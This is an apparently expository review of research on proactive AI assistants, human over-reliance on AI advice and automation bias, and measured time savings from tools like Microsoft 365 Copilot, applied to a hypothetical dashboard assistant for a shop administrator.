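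Horvitz built these choices into LookOut, a program that helped Microsoft Outlook users schedule meetings. When the user opened an email, LookOut estimated from its text the probability that they would want to see their calendar or make an appointment. It then did nothing, asked whether they wanted help, or filled in an appointment for them to correct. If the user didn't answer, it disappeared after a time that depended on how likely they were to want the service. If it couldn't identify the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the right week instead of guessing. Horvitz recommends such partial help when the software is uncertain, because a correct first step saves the user some work and leaves nothing to undo.

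The rule is sound, but a developer has to estimate the values it uses. A language model can estimate *p* from much richer evidence than Lumière used, because it can read the document as well as the clicks. It still needs a separate estimate of how much an interruption disrupts the user, which varies from person to person and from minute to minute. The most direct way to get one is to make offers and record how people respond.

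### A field study at JetBrains

For *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (2026), Kuo, Sergeyuk and colleagues added proactive suggestions about code quality to Fleet, a code editor made by JetBrains, and tested them with professional programmers. Two of the four authors work at JetBrains. Seven developers tried an early version and disliked having the chat panel open by itself. The final version showed a small notification instead, and the chat opened only if the developer clicked on it.

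The main study took place in May and June 2025. Participants used the editor for five days on their own projects, in 12 programming languages between them. Fifteen developers completed the surveys, and the editor recorded 229 offers of help on 18 machines. Three kinds of event led to an offer:

| Trigger | Offers | Opened | Not opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer made a commit, which saves a finished set of changes to the project's history | 155 | 52% | 48% |
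| The developer gave the AI an ambiguous instruction | 35 | 46% | 23% dismissed, 31% ignored |
| The developer rejected an edit by the AI | 39 | 31% | 62% dismissed, the rest ignored |

Kuo and colleagues conclude that timing is critical. A commit is a natural breakpoint, at which one participant described being "still in the mindset of wanting to submit good code". After rejecting an edit, developers usually had something else in mind, and another participant said the assistant's offers felt "like advertisement".

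Timing is a plausible explanation, but the offers also differed in other ways. After a commit, the assistant offered to review finished work. After a rejected edit, it offered more help from a tool that had just failed. The commit notification appeared in the corner of the screen, while the others appeared in the code near the cursor. Isolating the effect of timing would have required making the same offer in the same place at different moments. The percentages also count offers that developers opened, not suggestions they used.

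Once developers had opened a chat, they took 45.4 seconds on average to accept or copy a suggestion the assistant offered unprompted, compared with 101.4 seconds for one they had requested. The comparison covers 33 unprompted and 50 requested suggestions. It leaves out suggestions that developers read and rejected, as well as the time they spent on notifications they didn't want.

The two groups also contained different kinds of suggestions. Example snippets, which the developer has to adapt, made up 42% of the requested suggestions and 15% of the proactive ones. Most of the proactive suggestions were patches that the developer could apply directly. The 56-second difference could be due mostly to this mix. The reported *p*-value of 0.0016 isn't reliable, because the test was designed for matched pairs and the researchers drew suggestions at random to get groups of equal size. The difference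 also doesn't show that proactive help saved the developers time overall.

The number of active machines fell from 18 on the first day to 8 on the fifth. Developers opened a similar share of the offers throughout, which Kuo and colleagues take as evidence that the feature's appeal wasn't just novelty. But if the people who disliked it stopped using it, the rate among the rest would stay steady or rise. People may also have stopped for unrelated reasons, such as a change of project. The records were anonymous, so the researchers couldn't link them to the surveys. It is unclear why 15 people met the requirement for five days of surveys when only 8 machines were active on the fifth day. The paper reports that 8 of the 18 participants kept using the feature after the required period, which is encouraging for a test version but less than half.

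In the final survey, only four of the 15 developers (27%) rated the suggestions as reliable, and 47% felt comfortable accepting them. Yet 66% said the feature helped them finish tasks more quickly. Suggestions that are often wrong can still be useful if the mistakes are easy to spot. One developer hadn't noticed that loading a file could cause an error until the assistant pointed it out. Another complained that the assistant sometimes presented a summary of a commit as its suggestions. Newer models would probably make fewer such mistakes, but their offers in the middle of a task wouldn't necessarily be more welcome.

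### Two experiments with student programmers

In *Need Help?* (2024), Chen, Zhu and colleagues gave 65 students programming tasks. Each student worked for 20 minutes with an ordinary chat assistant and 20 minutes with one of three proactive versions. The proactive assistants read the student's code and added expandable one-line suggestions to the chat panel. They made suggestions when the student paused or a program failed, but not while the student was typing.

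| Proactive version | Increase in tests passed, compared with ordinary chat | Students who preferred it to ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|
| Up to three suggestions, at least 20 seconds apart | 18% | 90% |
| The same, with a preview of each change in the code | 12.1% | 80% |
| Up to five suggestions, with a wait of only 5 seconds | 11.6% | 47% |

All three groups got more of their code working, but the frequent suggestions annoyed people. Students who received them expanded more suggestions per task than the first group (9.5 compared with 6.4) but copied fewer (2.1 compared with 3.1), though these differences weren't statistically significant. The frequent version also lacked some of the instructions that guided the model in the others, so the shorter wait may not be the only reason people liked it less.

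A bigger problem is that the ordinary chat assistant couldn't see students' code, so they had to copy or describe it. One student said it was "pretty useless" because it lacked context. Some or all of the improvement could have come from letting the assistant see the page, which a dashboard company could do without letting its assistant interrupt anyone.

*Assistance or Disruption?* (Pu, Lazaro and colleagues, 2025) compared three versions of a coding assistant called Codellaborator. The first only responded to requests. The second could also send messages and edit the code without being asked. The third added a visible cursor, a label showing its current activity and separate conversations attached to particular lines of code. Eighteen students each did one task with each version.

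| | Only on request | Proactive | Proactive, with visible activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time to interpret a response | 34.5 s | 19.8 s | 18.7 s |
| How disruptive it felt (1 to 7) | 1.56 | 4.61 | 3.78 |

The students interpreted proactive help faster, as the JetBrains developers did, but they didn't finish their tasks any sooner. This is a good reason not to treat the time spent on each suggestion as a measure of productivity. The visible cursor may have made the assistant less disruptive, but the difference between the two proactive versions was small enough to be due to chance.

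The experiment recorded 398 proactive moments. Students used 53.3%, ignored or didn't notice 34.7%, and found 12.1% disruptive. They responded best after pasting several lines of code (73.1%), writing a comment (69.2%) or running the program (66.7%). Comments also led to some of the disruptions, because students writing notes for themselves didn't expect a reply. Offering help after 30 seconds without activity was a poor choice. Students said they were often working on a difficult problem during these pauses, when the researchers had expected them to have little to think about.

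About a third of the disruptions came while students were writing code they had already planned, more than in any other stage. There were 18 disruptions in that stage and 4 during debugging, and the rate per interaction was about three times as high. Someone who has just seen a program fail is probably already looking for help. On the shop's dashboard, the equivalent moment would be just after the administrator saves a change and errors increase.

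### When the offer itself is the problem

Good timing may not be enough if people resent the offer. Harari and Amir (2025), in *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*, tested whether unrequested help makes people feel less competent. They asked 761 full-time workers in the United States to imagine preparing a presentation for a client. In some versions, the worker asked ChatGPT or a colleague for help, while in others the helper sent a message that began, "Hey, let me help you with this." Participants then rated statements such as "This helper makes me question my competence".

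The average threat score was 2.37 when the worker had asked ChatGPT for help and 2.70 when they hadn't. When the help came from a human colleague, the scores were 1.83 and 2.83, respectively. People who felt more threatened were less willing to accept the help or use it again.

A second experiment, with 571 workers, compared requested help from an AI add-on for PowerPoint with an unrequested offer to work on the presentation and an unrequested finished draft. The threat scores were 2.47 for requested help, 2.93 for the offer and 2.84 for the draft. Asking first didn't make unrequested help significantly less threatening. Under Horvitz's rule, the drawbacks of asking may therefore include this sense of threat as well as the few seconds it takes to answer.

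These effects were small, and nobody used a real assistant. The stories also differed in more than who spoke first, because a worker who asks for help already wants it. The offer itself contained no useful information. A message that reports an event, such as checkout errors doubling since 11:52, seems less likely to hurt the administrator's pride than "let me help you with this".

*Oops, Not Now* (2026), by Li, Maram and colleagues, reports a similar result from real use. They built an assistant for a puzzle game that teaches parallel programming by having players connect parts of a board. By default, the assistant commented on every new connection, with no minimum time between comments. Ten people with computer science degrees played one level with the assistant and another with a display of other players' solutions. At least five of them minimised or abandoned the assistant. Four objected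 to the interruptions, and one of these said it gave feedback "even though you haven't finished your updates". Another player got advice about an object they had already removed.

Several players who disliked the interruptions valued the same explanations when they asked for them. Li and colleagues compare their assistant to Clippy and conclude that a game assistant should wait for the player by default. The evidence supports this for an assistant that comments on every move, but it is weaker against proactive help in general. Some of the comments were also repetitive or out of date, and struggling with a puzzle is part of the game, whereas few administrators enjoy working out for themselves why a checkout is failing.

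### Offers that are easy to ignore

Writers were much happier with the frequent offers that Zhang, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested in *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing*. Sixteen employees of a large software company spent a week using an experimental text editor in which they created their own AI "partners" and decided what each one should do and when it should step in. One writer's partner suggested research findings when the writer was trying to support a point with facts.

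When a partner had a suggestion, a small tag with its name appeared beside the text. If the writer kept typing, the tag faded and disappeared after 15 seconds. If the writer clicked it, the partner showed its suggestion as a question and could draft the change if asked.

The partners made 1,100 offers over 66 writing sessions, or about one a minute. Writers opened 41.7% of them, yet rated the help 8.1 out of 10 for helpfulness and 7.9 for timeliness. They ignored 64% of offers that followed a pause, 56% of those at the end of a sentence and 35% of those that followed a text selection, which is the closest of the three to a request.

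The study had no comparison group, and people may judge an assistant more kindly if they set it up themselves. But the contrast with the puzzle game suggests that frequency alone doesn't make an assistant annoying. The studies differed in at least five design features: the trigger, the delay before an offer (timing), how much the offer stood out (prominence), how often offers came (frequency) and how the user got rid of them (dismissal).

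| Study | Trigger and timing | Prominence | Frequency | Dismissal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuo and colleagues | After a commit, an ambiguous instruction or a rejected edit | Small notification | Tied to these events | Close or ignore it |
| Chen and colleagues | After a 5-second pause, or at once after an error | One-line summaries in the chat | At least 20 seconds apart, or 5 in one version | Delete or ignore them |
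| Pu and colleagues | Six kinds of activity, including a 30-second pause | Chat messages and direct edits to the code | Less often after the user ignored offers based on pauses or selections | Ignore the message or reverse the edit |
| Li and colleagues | At every new connection | Messages during play | No minimum gap | Minimise the assistant or turn off its comments |
| Zhang and colleagues | After a pause, sentence or selection, if it met the writer's own condition | Small tag beside the text | About once a minute | Keep typing |

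Only two of these studies compared different proactive designs, and both changed several features at once, so it is impossible to tell which feature matters most. Ease of dismissal is a good candidate, because it determines how much work a wrong guess causes. An assistant that guesses wrong half the time can be tolerable if the user can dismiss a suggestion by continuing to type, but not if the user has to undo its edits.

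In both studies that measured how people responded, a pause was a weak signal that the user wanted help. One writer in Zhang and colleagues' study welcomed help during "brain fade", but others had paused to think about the next sentence. Lumière's designers had already allowed for this ambiguity in the 1990s. The writers in Zhang and colleagues' study added a condition about the text, such as a claim that lacks evidence, so the software used the pause only to decide when to check whether a partner could help.

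### Is unrequested help worth having?

People can't ask about a problem they haven't noticed, so an assistant that only answers questions will miss some of the cases where it could help most. In *Need Help?*, the instructions told all the students to write tests for their code. On the larger tasks, 13.3% did so with the ordinary assistant and 33.3% with the proactive ones. Proactive help is also useful to people who know they are stuck but can't describe the problem. One of the writers said, "I don't even know what question to ask." Another was annoyed that a partner stayed silent when it could have helped.

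But every offer takes some attention, even if the user ignores it. To speak up at the right moment, an assistant also has to read the user's work without being asked, which Agent Lee and GoodData's assistant don't do. And a wrong offer can do more harm than no offer. Lumière's Excel users lost time on features they didn't need because an expert had mentioned them. Similarly, a confident but mistaken message about the payment provider might lead an administrator to stop looking for the faulty route.

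For a dashboard, the evidence supports having the assistant speak unasked only when something has gone wrong that the user would want to know about, especially just after they have made a change. An ordinary alarm can report that errors have passed 5%, and its fixed rule is easier to predict than a language model. The assistant can add a likely cause, such as the 11:52 edit to the checkout route. A badge on the panel is enough for most messages, but a failing checkout justifies a more prominent alert. One message per incident is usually enough, and it should disappear if the errors stop.

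The case for unprompted tips about features and shortcuts is much weaker. Each tip helps only a little, so under Horvitz's rule the assistant would need to be very sure that the user wanted it. The company may also have its own reasons to promote a feature, and users who suspect this will trust the next warning less. Tips should be off until the user turns them on, or at least stop after the user ignores a few.

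Companies that test such offers would do better to measure whether administrators fix faults sooner, and how many turn the offers off, than to count clicks. Lumière's experts thought their advice was working because users acted on it, and a dashboard company could make the same mistake with clicks. The students who got the most frequent suggestions opened more of them than the others did, but fewer than half of that group wanted to keep the assistant.

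## Do users rely on the assistant too much?

The administrator has to decide whether to believe the assistant's diagnosis, whether or not they asked for it. Suppose it reports that the 11:52 edit broke the checkout. If the report is right and the administrator doubts it, the shop loses orders while they look elsewhere for the cause. If it's wrong and they accept it, the checkout stays broken. People can trust an assistant too little as well as too much, and we can't tell which from the number of suggestions they accept.

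### Measuring reliance

Researchers look separately at the cases where the advice was right and the cases where it was wrong:

- Over-reliance rate = wrong advice accepted ÷ wrong advice given
- Under-reliance rate = right advice rejected ÷ right advice given

Appropriate reliance means accepting right advice and correcting wrong advice, which keeps the rates of over-reliance and under-reliance close to zero. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) measures over-reliance as the share of an AI's mistakes that a person accepts, so someone who accepts eight of ten mistakes has a rate of 80%.

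Suppose an assistant gives 100 diagnoses, 90 right and 10 wrong. For simplicity, assume that a user who rejects a wrong diagnosis always finds the right one, and one who rejects a right diagnosis always ends up with a wrong one.

| | Accepts everything | Doubts a lot | Checks well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right diagnoses rejected (of 90) | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| Wrong diagnoses accepted (of 10) | 10 | 3 | 2 |
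| Under-reliance rate | 0% | 10% | 1% |
| Over-reliance rate | 100% | 30% | 20% |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 90 | 88 | 97 |

The user who accepts everything makes fewer wrong decisions overall than the doubter, despite catching none of the assistant's mistakes. The doubter makes seven fewer bad acceptances but nine more bad rejections, so doubting is better if a bad acceptance does more than about 1.3 times as much harm as a bad rejection. That is likely when accepting means changing a live route.

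Checking also takes time. If the assistant were right 99 times in 100 and each check took two minutes, the user would spend 200 minutes, on average, to find one mistake. That would be a waste if the mistake were a badly worded chart title, but not if it were a refund to every customer. A high over-reliance rate is therefore a reason to look at how much harm the mistakes do, and doesn't by itself prove that people are careless.

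The rate can also include mistakes people would have made without the assistant. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' work with AI, describes a stricter measure from a 2012 review by Goddard and colleagues. This measure counts only cases in which someone first judged correctly and then switched to the system's wrong answer. To use it, researchers have to record people's answers before showing them the advice.

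While a dashboard is in live use, nobody knows which diagnoses are wrong, so the company can't calculate either rate directly. It could plant known faults in a test system, or it could watch for signs of over-reliance, such as an administrator accepting a diagnosis without opening the error chart. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) takes the second approach. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) credits that study with showing that people's behaviour during a task reveals over-reliance that can't be seen in the final result.

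### Automation bias

People relied too much on machines long before language models existed. Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated system's output and discount information that contradicts it. It can lead to errors of commission, in which someone follows wrong advice, such as advice to restore a route that was already working. It can also lead to errors of omission, in which someone misses a problem because the system didn't report it. For example, an administrator who used to check the error chart every hour might stop because the assistant sends alerts, and then miss a failure that the assistant didn't report. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes both kinds of error among people using non-AI systems in aviation and monitoring tasks.

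*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the earlier experiments. Researchers had usually treated automation bias separately from complacency, in which people stop monitoring a system closely enough. Parasuraman and Manzey explain both in terms of attention. Complacency appears when people are doing several things at once and their manual work competes with the automated task for attention. An administrator issuing refunds while an assistant repairs the checkout is in this position.

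Some of the largest measured effects come from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

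Experts did better, but still got more than half of these cases wrong. The setup was unusually harsh, because the system made no mistakes at first, which led readers to trust it, and then made mistakes 30% of the time. The size of the effect in ordinary use is less clear. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of automated readings of heart tracings in which clinicians accepted a wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in about a quarter of cases.

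### Do explanations help?

To reduce overreliance, an assistant could explain its answers so that users can spot bad reasoning. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested this with 1,626 people on three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from a law school admission test. They chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people working alone, because people could have done well just by copying a more accurate AI.

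On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone and the AI scored 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence, as a percentage, scored 89%. Highlighting the words behind the AI's answer didn't raise the score further (88%). On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explanations seem to have persuaded people to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. They made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

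On the book reviews, explaining the AI's answer improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of its mistakes there were easy to spot, so participants may have learned to trust it less. The team also tried showing reasons for the second-best answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with its low-confidence answers less often, but they didn't make significantly more correct decisions overall.

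People liked the better explanations anyway. On the beer reviews, 70% found the AI useful when it came with these two-sided explanations written by a person, compared with 57% when it showed only its confidence. A company that judged explanations by user ratings could easily conclude that they worked.

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that explanations fail to reduce overreliance on an AI when checking them is as much work as doing the task. They propose that people weigh the effort of checking against the risk of a mistake. They tested this in five experiments with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time.

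Highlighting the AI's path to the exit reduced over-reliance in large mazes, which were hard to solve unaided, but had no measurable effect in small and medium ones. Writing the path out in words ("left, left, up, right") was no better than giving no explanation, because people had to trace every step. People also over-relied on the AI less when more was at stake, with a bonus of 50 cents instead of one cent for each correct maze.

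The clearest explanation turned the path blue from the point where it went through a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong exit. That group is small, but the result suggests people readily reject an answer when the mistake is easy to see.

However, whenever the maze AI was wrong, its path visibly broke a rule. A language model's explanations usually don't make errors this visible. A model that blames the wrong edit can write a paragraph in which every sentence sounds reasonable. For the shop, checking such a paragraph is probably more like checking the written directions than the highlighted path. A chart with the 11:52 edit marked would be much easier to check, because the administrator could see at once if the errors had started at 11:40.

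### Making people think first

Another remedy, called cognitive forcing, is to make people think before they see or accept the advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three versions. In one, people answered first and could change their answer after seeing the AI's. In another, they had to click a button to see the AI's suggestion. In the third, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion while a message claimed that the AI was processing the image.

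The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. These are the results for the first choice, with two of the ratings people gave afterwards:

| | No AI | AI with an explanation | AI with cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
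| Correct, meals the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice | – | 64% | 48% |
| "The system was complex" (1 to 5) | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |
| "I would like to use this system frequently" (1 to 5) | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |

Cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance by 16 percentage points, but people still followed nearly half of the AI's wrong choices. On the meals where the AI was wrong, they would have done much better without it. Forcing made no difference to the score across all meals. Since it helped when the AI was wrong, people must have done slightly worse when the AI was right, perhaps because they rejected some good advice. Forcing is therefore most useful where accepting a bad answer does much more harm than rejecting a good one.

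Buçinca and colleagues report a trade-off between how well a design worked and how much people liked it. Participants who trusted and liked the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong. But between the two kinds of design, only the difference in perceived complexity was statistically significant. People rated the forcing designs slightly lower for trust and liking, but either difference could be due to chance.

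Forcing significantly helped only people who enjoy demanding mental work to get both the ingredient and the best replacement right. When the AI was wrong, their score on this measure rose from 2% to 11%, while other people's went from 3% to 6%.

The three versions did about equally well, so a dashboard company could choose the one that takes the least of its users' time. A 30-second wait would take up 20 minutes a day for an administrator who asks 40 questions. It might not make them think, since the people in Pu and colleagues' study of waiting for an agent spent much of the time in other browser tabs. Asking "What do you think caused this?" before showing a diagnosis takes only a few seconds, and an administrator often has a hunch already. The question would be irritating for routine lookups, so the assistant should probably ask it only before diagnoses that lead to a risky change.

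### Warnings, uncertainty and silence

Many chatbots permanently display a notice that they can make mistakes. The notice places almost no burden on users, but it probably achieves very little. It appears under every answer, so it can't help users decide which answers to doubt. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* cites a randomised trial that, according to its title, found that such warnings "fail".

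A confidence figure is more specific, but the evidence that it helps is mixed. In Bansal and colleagues' experiments, people who saw only the AI's answer and confidence did well. In the meal experiment, some people saw a line such as "The AI is 60% confident in its suggestion" when the AI was unsure, and they did no better than people who saw only an explanation. The figure also has to be accurate. Bansal and colleagues had to adjust their model's confidence scores, which were unreliable at first, so that answers with 70% confidence, for example, would be right about 70% of the time.

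A language model can also express doubt in words and say where it comes from. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a paper on fact-checking with AI, cites work from 2024 and 2025 suggesting that this can reduce over-reliance by drawing attention to inconsistencies, but notes that research on explanations and reliance in general has produced conflicting findings. For the shop, "The edit came two minutes before the errors, but I couldn't see the payment provider's status" would tell the administrator what to check next, while "I'm 70% sure" would not.

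An assistant could also stay silent when it is likely to be wrong. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with 259 clinicians in nine US states, who decided how to treat patients with acute respiratory failure. Wrong AI predictions made their decisions significantly worse than when they worked alone. Hiding those predictions restored some of the lost accuracy, but clinicians then became more likely not to treat patients who needed treatment.

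They may have taken the AI's silence as a sign that nothing was wrong, which would be an error of omission. The effect appeared only among clinicians who had never used AI, so people may learn with experience what silence means. An assistant that can't find the fault should probably tell the administrator so, because an empty panel can suggest that the checkout is working.

AI advice can also make professionals more accurate. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) studied an assistant called AI Consult during real patient visits at Penda Health clinics in Kenya. In visits where the software found more to comment on, clinicians who received its alerts made fewer treatment errors than those who didn't. Responding to the alerts took them time, and one clinician asked for fewer prompts. A language model, GPT-4.1, rated the errors in this comparison, and it may have favoured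 treatment that followed another model's advice. The study is still useful alongside experiments that look only at wrong advice, because an assistant can cause some mistakes and still prevent more.

### Do people think less?

Over-reliance concerns single decisions, but a broader worry is that people who use AI every day put less thought into their work. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 people who used AI at work. Participants reported some critical thinking, such as checking an answer against another source, in about 60% of the 936 tasks they described.

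People who were more confident that the AI could do a task were less likely to report critical thinking. In the team's statistical model, each extra point of confidence in the AI was associated with roughly half the odds of reporting it. People who were confident in their own ability, or in their ability to judge the AI's answers, were more likely to report critical thinking. General trust in AI made no significant difference once the model accounted for confidence in the particular task.

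Most people also said that AI made thinking easier. In 79% of the answers, people reported that understanding material took less effort with AI, compared with 55% for evaluating it. Evaluation also had the largest share of answers reporting more effort, at 16%. Lee and colleagues describe a shift from doing the task to overseeing it, in which people spend less time gathering information and more time verifying it.

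All of this is self-reported. The survey didn't test anyone's critical thinking or check whether the work was any good. Someone who has stopped checking may not notice, and so can't report it, and less effort can just mean that a tool is useful. The direction of the link with confidence is also unclear. People may think less because they trust the AI, or they may trust it on easy tasks that need little thought. In 55 of the 319 responses, people said they hadn't thought critically because the task was trivial.

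We also learn little about what people do from what they say about trust. Most of the software engineers surveyed in *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (2026) said they wouldn't put AI-written code into a live product without human review. Yet frequent reliance on AI for support was common, and 19 participants described it as their preferred source of help. An administrator could similarly say they wouldn't trust Agent Lee blindly and still ask it first every time.

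### Do people learn less?

To measure performance directly, Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers two short tasks that required Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Half could use a chat assistant that could see their code and write complete solutions. The assistant ran on GPT-4o, which is now an old model. Everyone had up to 35 minutes and was told to work as fast as possible. They then took a quiz on Trio without using AI.

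The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz. The paper reports this as a 17% difference, although 4.15 out of 27 is about 15 percentage points. The AI group didn't finish significantly faster on average. All 26 people in it completed both tasks, though, while four people in the other group ran out of time. The largest gap was in questions about finding errors in code. People without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them on their own, which is probably how they learned.

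More than half of the participants had been coding for at least seven years, though Anthropic, where Tamkin works, describes them as mostly junior. Those without AI scored higher at every level of experience.

Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI group by how they had used the assistant:

| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
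| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then had it write the rest | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors again and again | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

These results suggest that AI help doesn't have to prevent learning. The people who asked only about concepts took no longer than those who handed over most of the work, and scored 30 points higher. But participants chose how to use the assistant, so the better learners may have been more curious or capable to begin with. The 86% comes from two people. Random assignment supports the overall difference between the groups, but the table is mainly useful for suggesting further experiments.

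Participants in the experiment used an unfamiliar tool for a single session and took the quiz straight afterwards, so the results don't show that experienced people lose skills they already have, or that the gap lasts. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) looks for longer-term effects in how successive groups of learners practise. It finds a change in practice style that is consistent with AI use, but states that its field tests don't show that AI caused it.

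The loss matters most for the shop's trainee. If the assistant repairs every broken route, the trainee may never learn how routes work, and so be unable to notice when it repairs the wrong one. An administrator who edits a DNS record once a year has much less to gain from learning how. A dashboard company could let users choose between "Fix it" and "Show me how to fix it", although none of these studies tested whether people would pick the slower option during an outage.

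### Does embedding make over-reliance worse?

An assistant inside a dashboard might encourage over-reliance more than a chatbot in a separate window, because its answers appear in an interface people already trust for facts, often as a pre-filled form with a button to apply it. This is plausible, but the evidence differs greatly for each part of the argument.

Researchers have studied prefilled text, mostly in medicine. In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) had nine eye doctors answer 144 questions about cataract surgery. The doctors wrote some answers from scratch, edited AI drafts of others, and for the rest told the AI how to change its draft. The drafts were generally accurate, but the team found occasional errors and signs of automation bias. Instructing the AI took less effort than editing by hand, but it was less precise and introduced mistakes. Because the study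 had only nine doctors, it is better evidence of how such errors arise than of how common they are.

*Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) examined 1,570 AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, of which clinicians used only 132 (8%). An automated checker found 0.27 errors per draft in the drafts they used and 0.69 in those they discarded. This is good evidence that people don't accept every draft they are given.

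Some subtle errors, such as failing to tell a patient to seek more urgent care, were slightly more common in the drafts that clinicians used. The increase for that error was 1.1 percentage points, or one or two drafts out of 132, so it could easily be chance. A real increase would still make sense, because a missing sentence is harder to notice than a wrong one. Users could likewise overlook a missing step in a dashboard form if the assistant had filled in every visible field correctly.

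None of these experiments varied where the advice appeared, so it is an inference that people transfer their trust in a dashboard's figures to the assistant beside them. An administrator who has relied on the error chart for years may well assume that a paragraph in the same typeface comes from the same data. Similarly, *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that confident language worsens automation bias, but notes that none of the studies it found had tested this directly.

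In Vasconcelos and colleagues' account, people weigh the effort of checking against the ease of accepting. If so, a one-click button should lead to less checking, but this is also an inference. Shen and Tamkin expect tools that complete code automatically, or act on their own, to harm learning more than a chat assistant does, because the user no longer has to think about how to phrase a question. Their experiment didn't include such a tool.

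But embedding can also make checking easier. A user of a separate chatbot has to go back to the dashboard, find the right chart and set the filters before testing a diagnosis. An embedded assistant can show the chart next to its answer and link to the 11:52 edit. By the same reasoning about effort, this should reduce over-reliance. The net effect will depend on whether checking or accepting gets easier.

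A company could test whether the assistant's place in the dashboard or its "Apply" button increases over-reliance. It would show administrators the same set of right and wrong diagnoses in four ways: in the dashboard or in a separate window, each with or without the button. If the over-reliance rate rose only with the button, the company could keep the panel and remove the button for risky changes. Until someone runs such a test, the case for putting the evidence beside the answer is stronger than the case for moving the assistant out of the dashboard.

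## Does an embedded assistant save time?

If the administrator finds the broken route in two minutes with the assistant and would have needed ten without it, the assistant has saved eight minutes. The dashboard can log the two minutes, but someone has to estimate the ten, because the search without the assistant never happened. A claim about time saved is therefore only as accurate as that estimate.

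### Usage, satisfaction and guesses

Usage figures, such as Agent Lee's daily tool calls, don't measure time saved. An assistant that needs three attempts at a repair makes more calls than one that gets it right the first time. Satisfaction scores don't measure time saved either, since people may like an assistant for making their work less tedious, even if the work takes just as long.

A survey can ask users how many minutes an assistant saved them. To answer, users must estimate how long the work would have taken without it and remember the time they spent writing requests, waiting and correcting answers. They can easily remember a report the assistant drafted in seconds and forget one they discarded.

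In a randomised rollout, a company gives the assistant to some workers, chosen at random, and compares them with the others. If the groups are large enough, they should be similar in everything except access, so the workers without the assistant can be used to estimate how long the work would have taken without it. Comparing the same people before and after they got the assistant would be much weaker evidence, because a quiet month could look like time saved.

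### A randomised rollout of Microsoft 365 Copilot

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) studied 7,137 workers at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. Each firm randomly chose which of its participants would get Microsoft 365 Copilot. The researchers followed both groups for up to six months using activity logs from Microsoft's email, meeting and document programs.

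The workers were free to ignore Copilot. On average they used it in 41% of the weeks, and about 10% never used it. The effects per week were:

| | Before the study | Effect of having access | Estimated effect on regular users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time on email | 11.7 hours | −1.3 hours | −3.6 hours |
| Email outside working hours | 2.2 hours | −0.3 hours | −0.8 hours |
| Working time in blocks of 30 minutes or more without email | 26.2 hours | +1.4 hours | +4.0 hours |
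| Email conversations answered | 13.6 | No clear change | No clear change |
| Time in video meetings | 5.2 hours | No clear change | No clear change |
| Time in Word | 1.6 hours | No clear change | No clear change |

The last column is for people who used Copilot in at least half the weeks. Comparing them directly with everybody else could mislead, because keen users may work differently anyway, so the calculation attributes the whole effect to workers who became regular users because they had access. The published figures imply that these workers were about 36% of the group, and 1.29 ÷ 0.36 is about 3.6 hours. That estimate is too high if occasional users also saved some time, but the 1.3-hour figure would not be affected.

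Workers didn't finish documents significantly sooner overall, but documents with several authors took 42 fewer hours, out of 288, from first edit to completion. Those hours include nights and weekends, so they measure how soon a document was ready, not how much work it took. The number of documents that workers completed as main author didn't clearly change.

People used Copilot most in meetings, yet they spent no less time in them. Dillon and colleagues suggest this is because a worker can reorganise an inbox alone but needs coworkers' agreement to shorten a meeting, and few coworkers had Copilot. Better meeting notes may also encourage people to do more of their work in meetings, which would cancel out any time saved.

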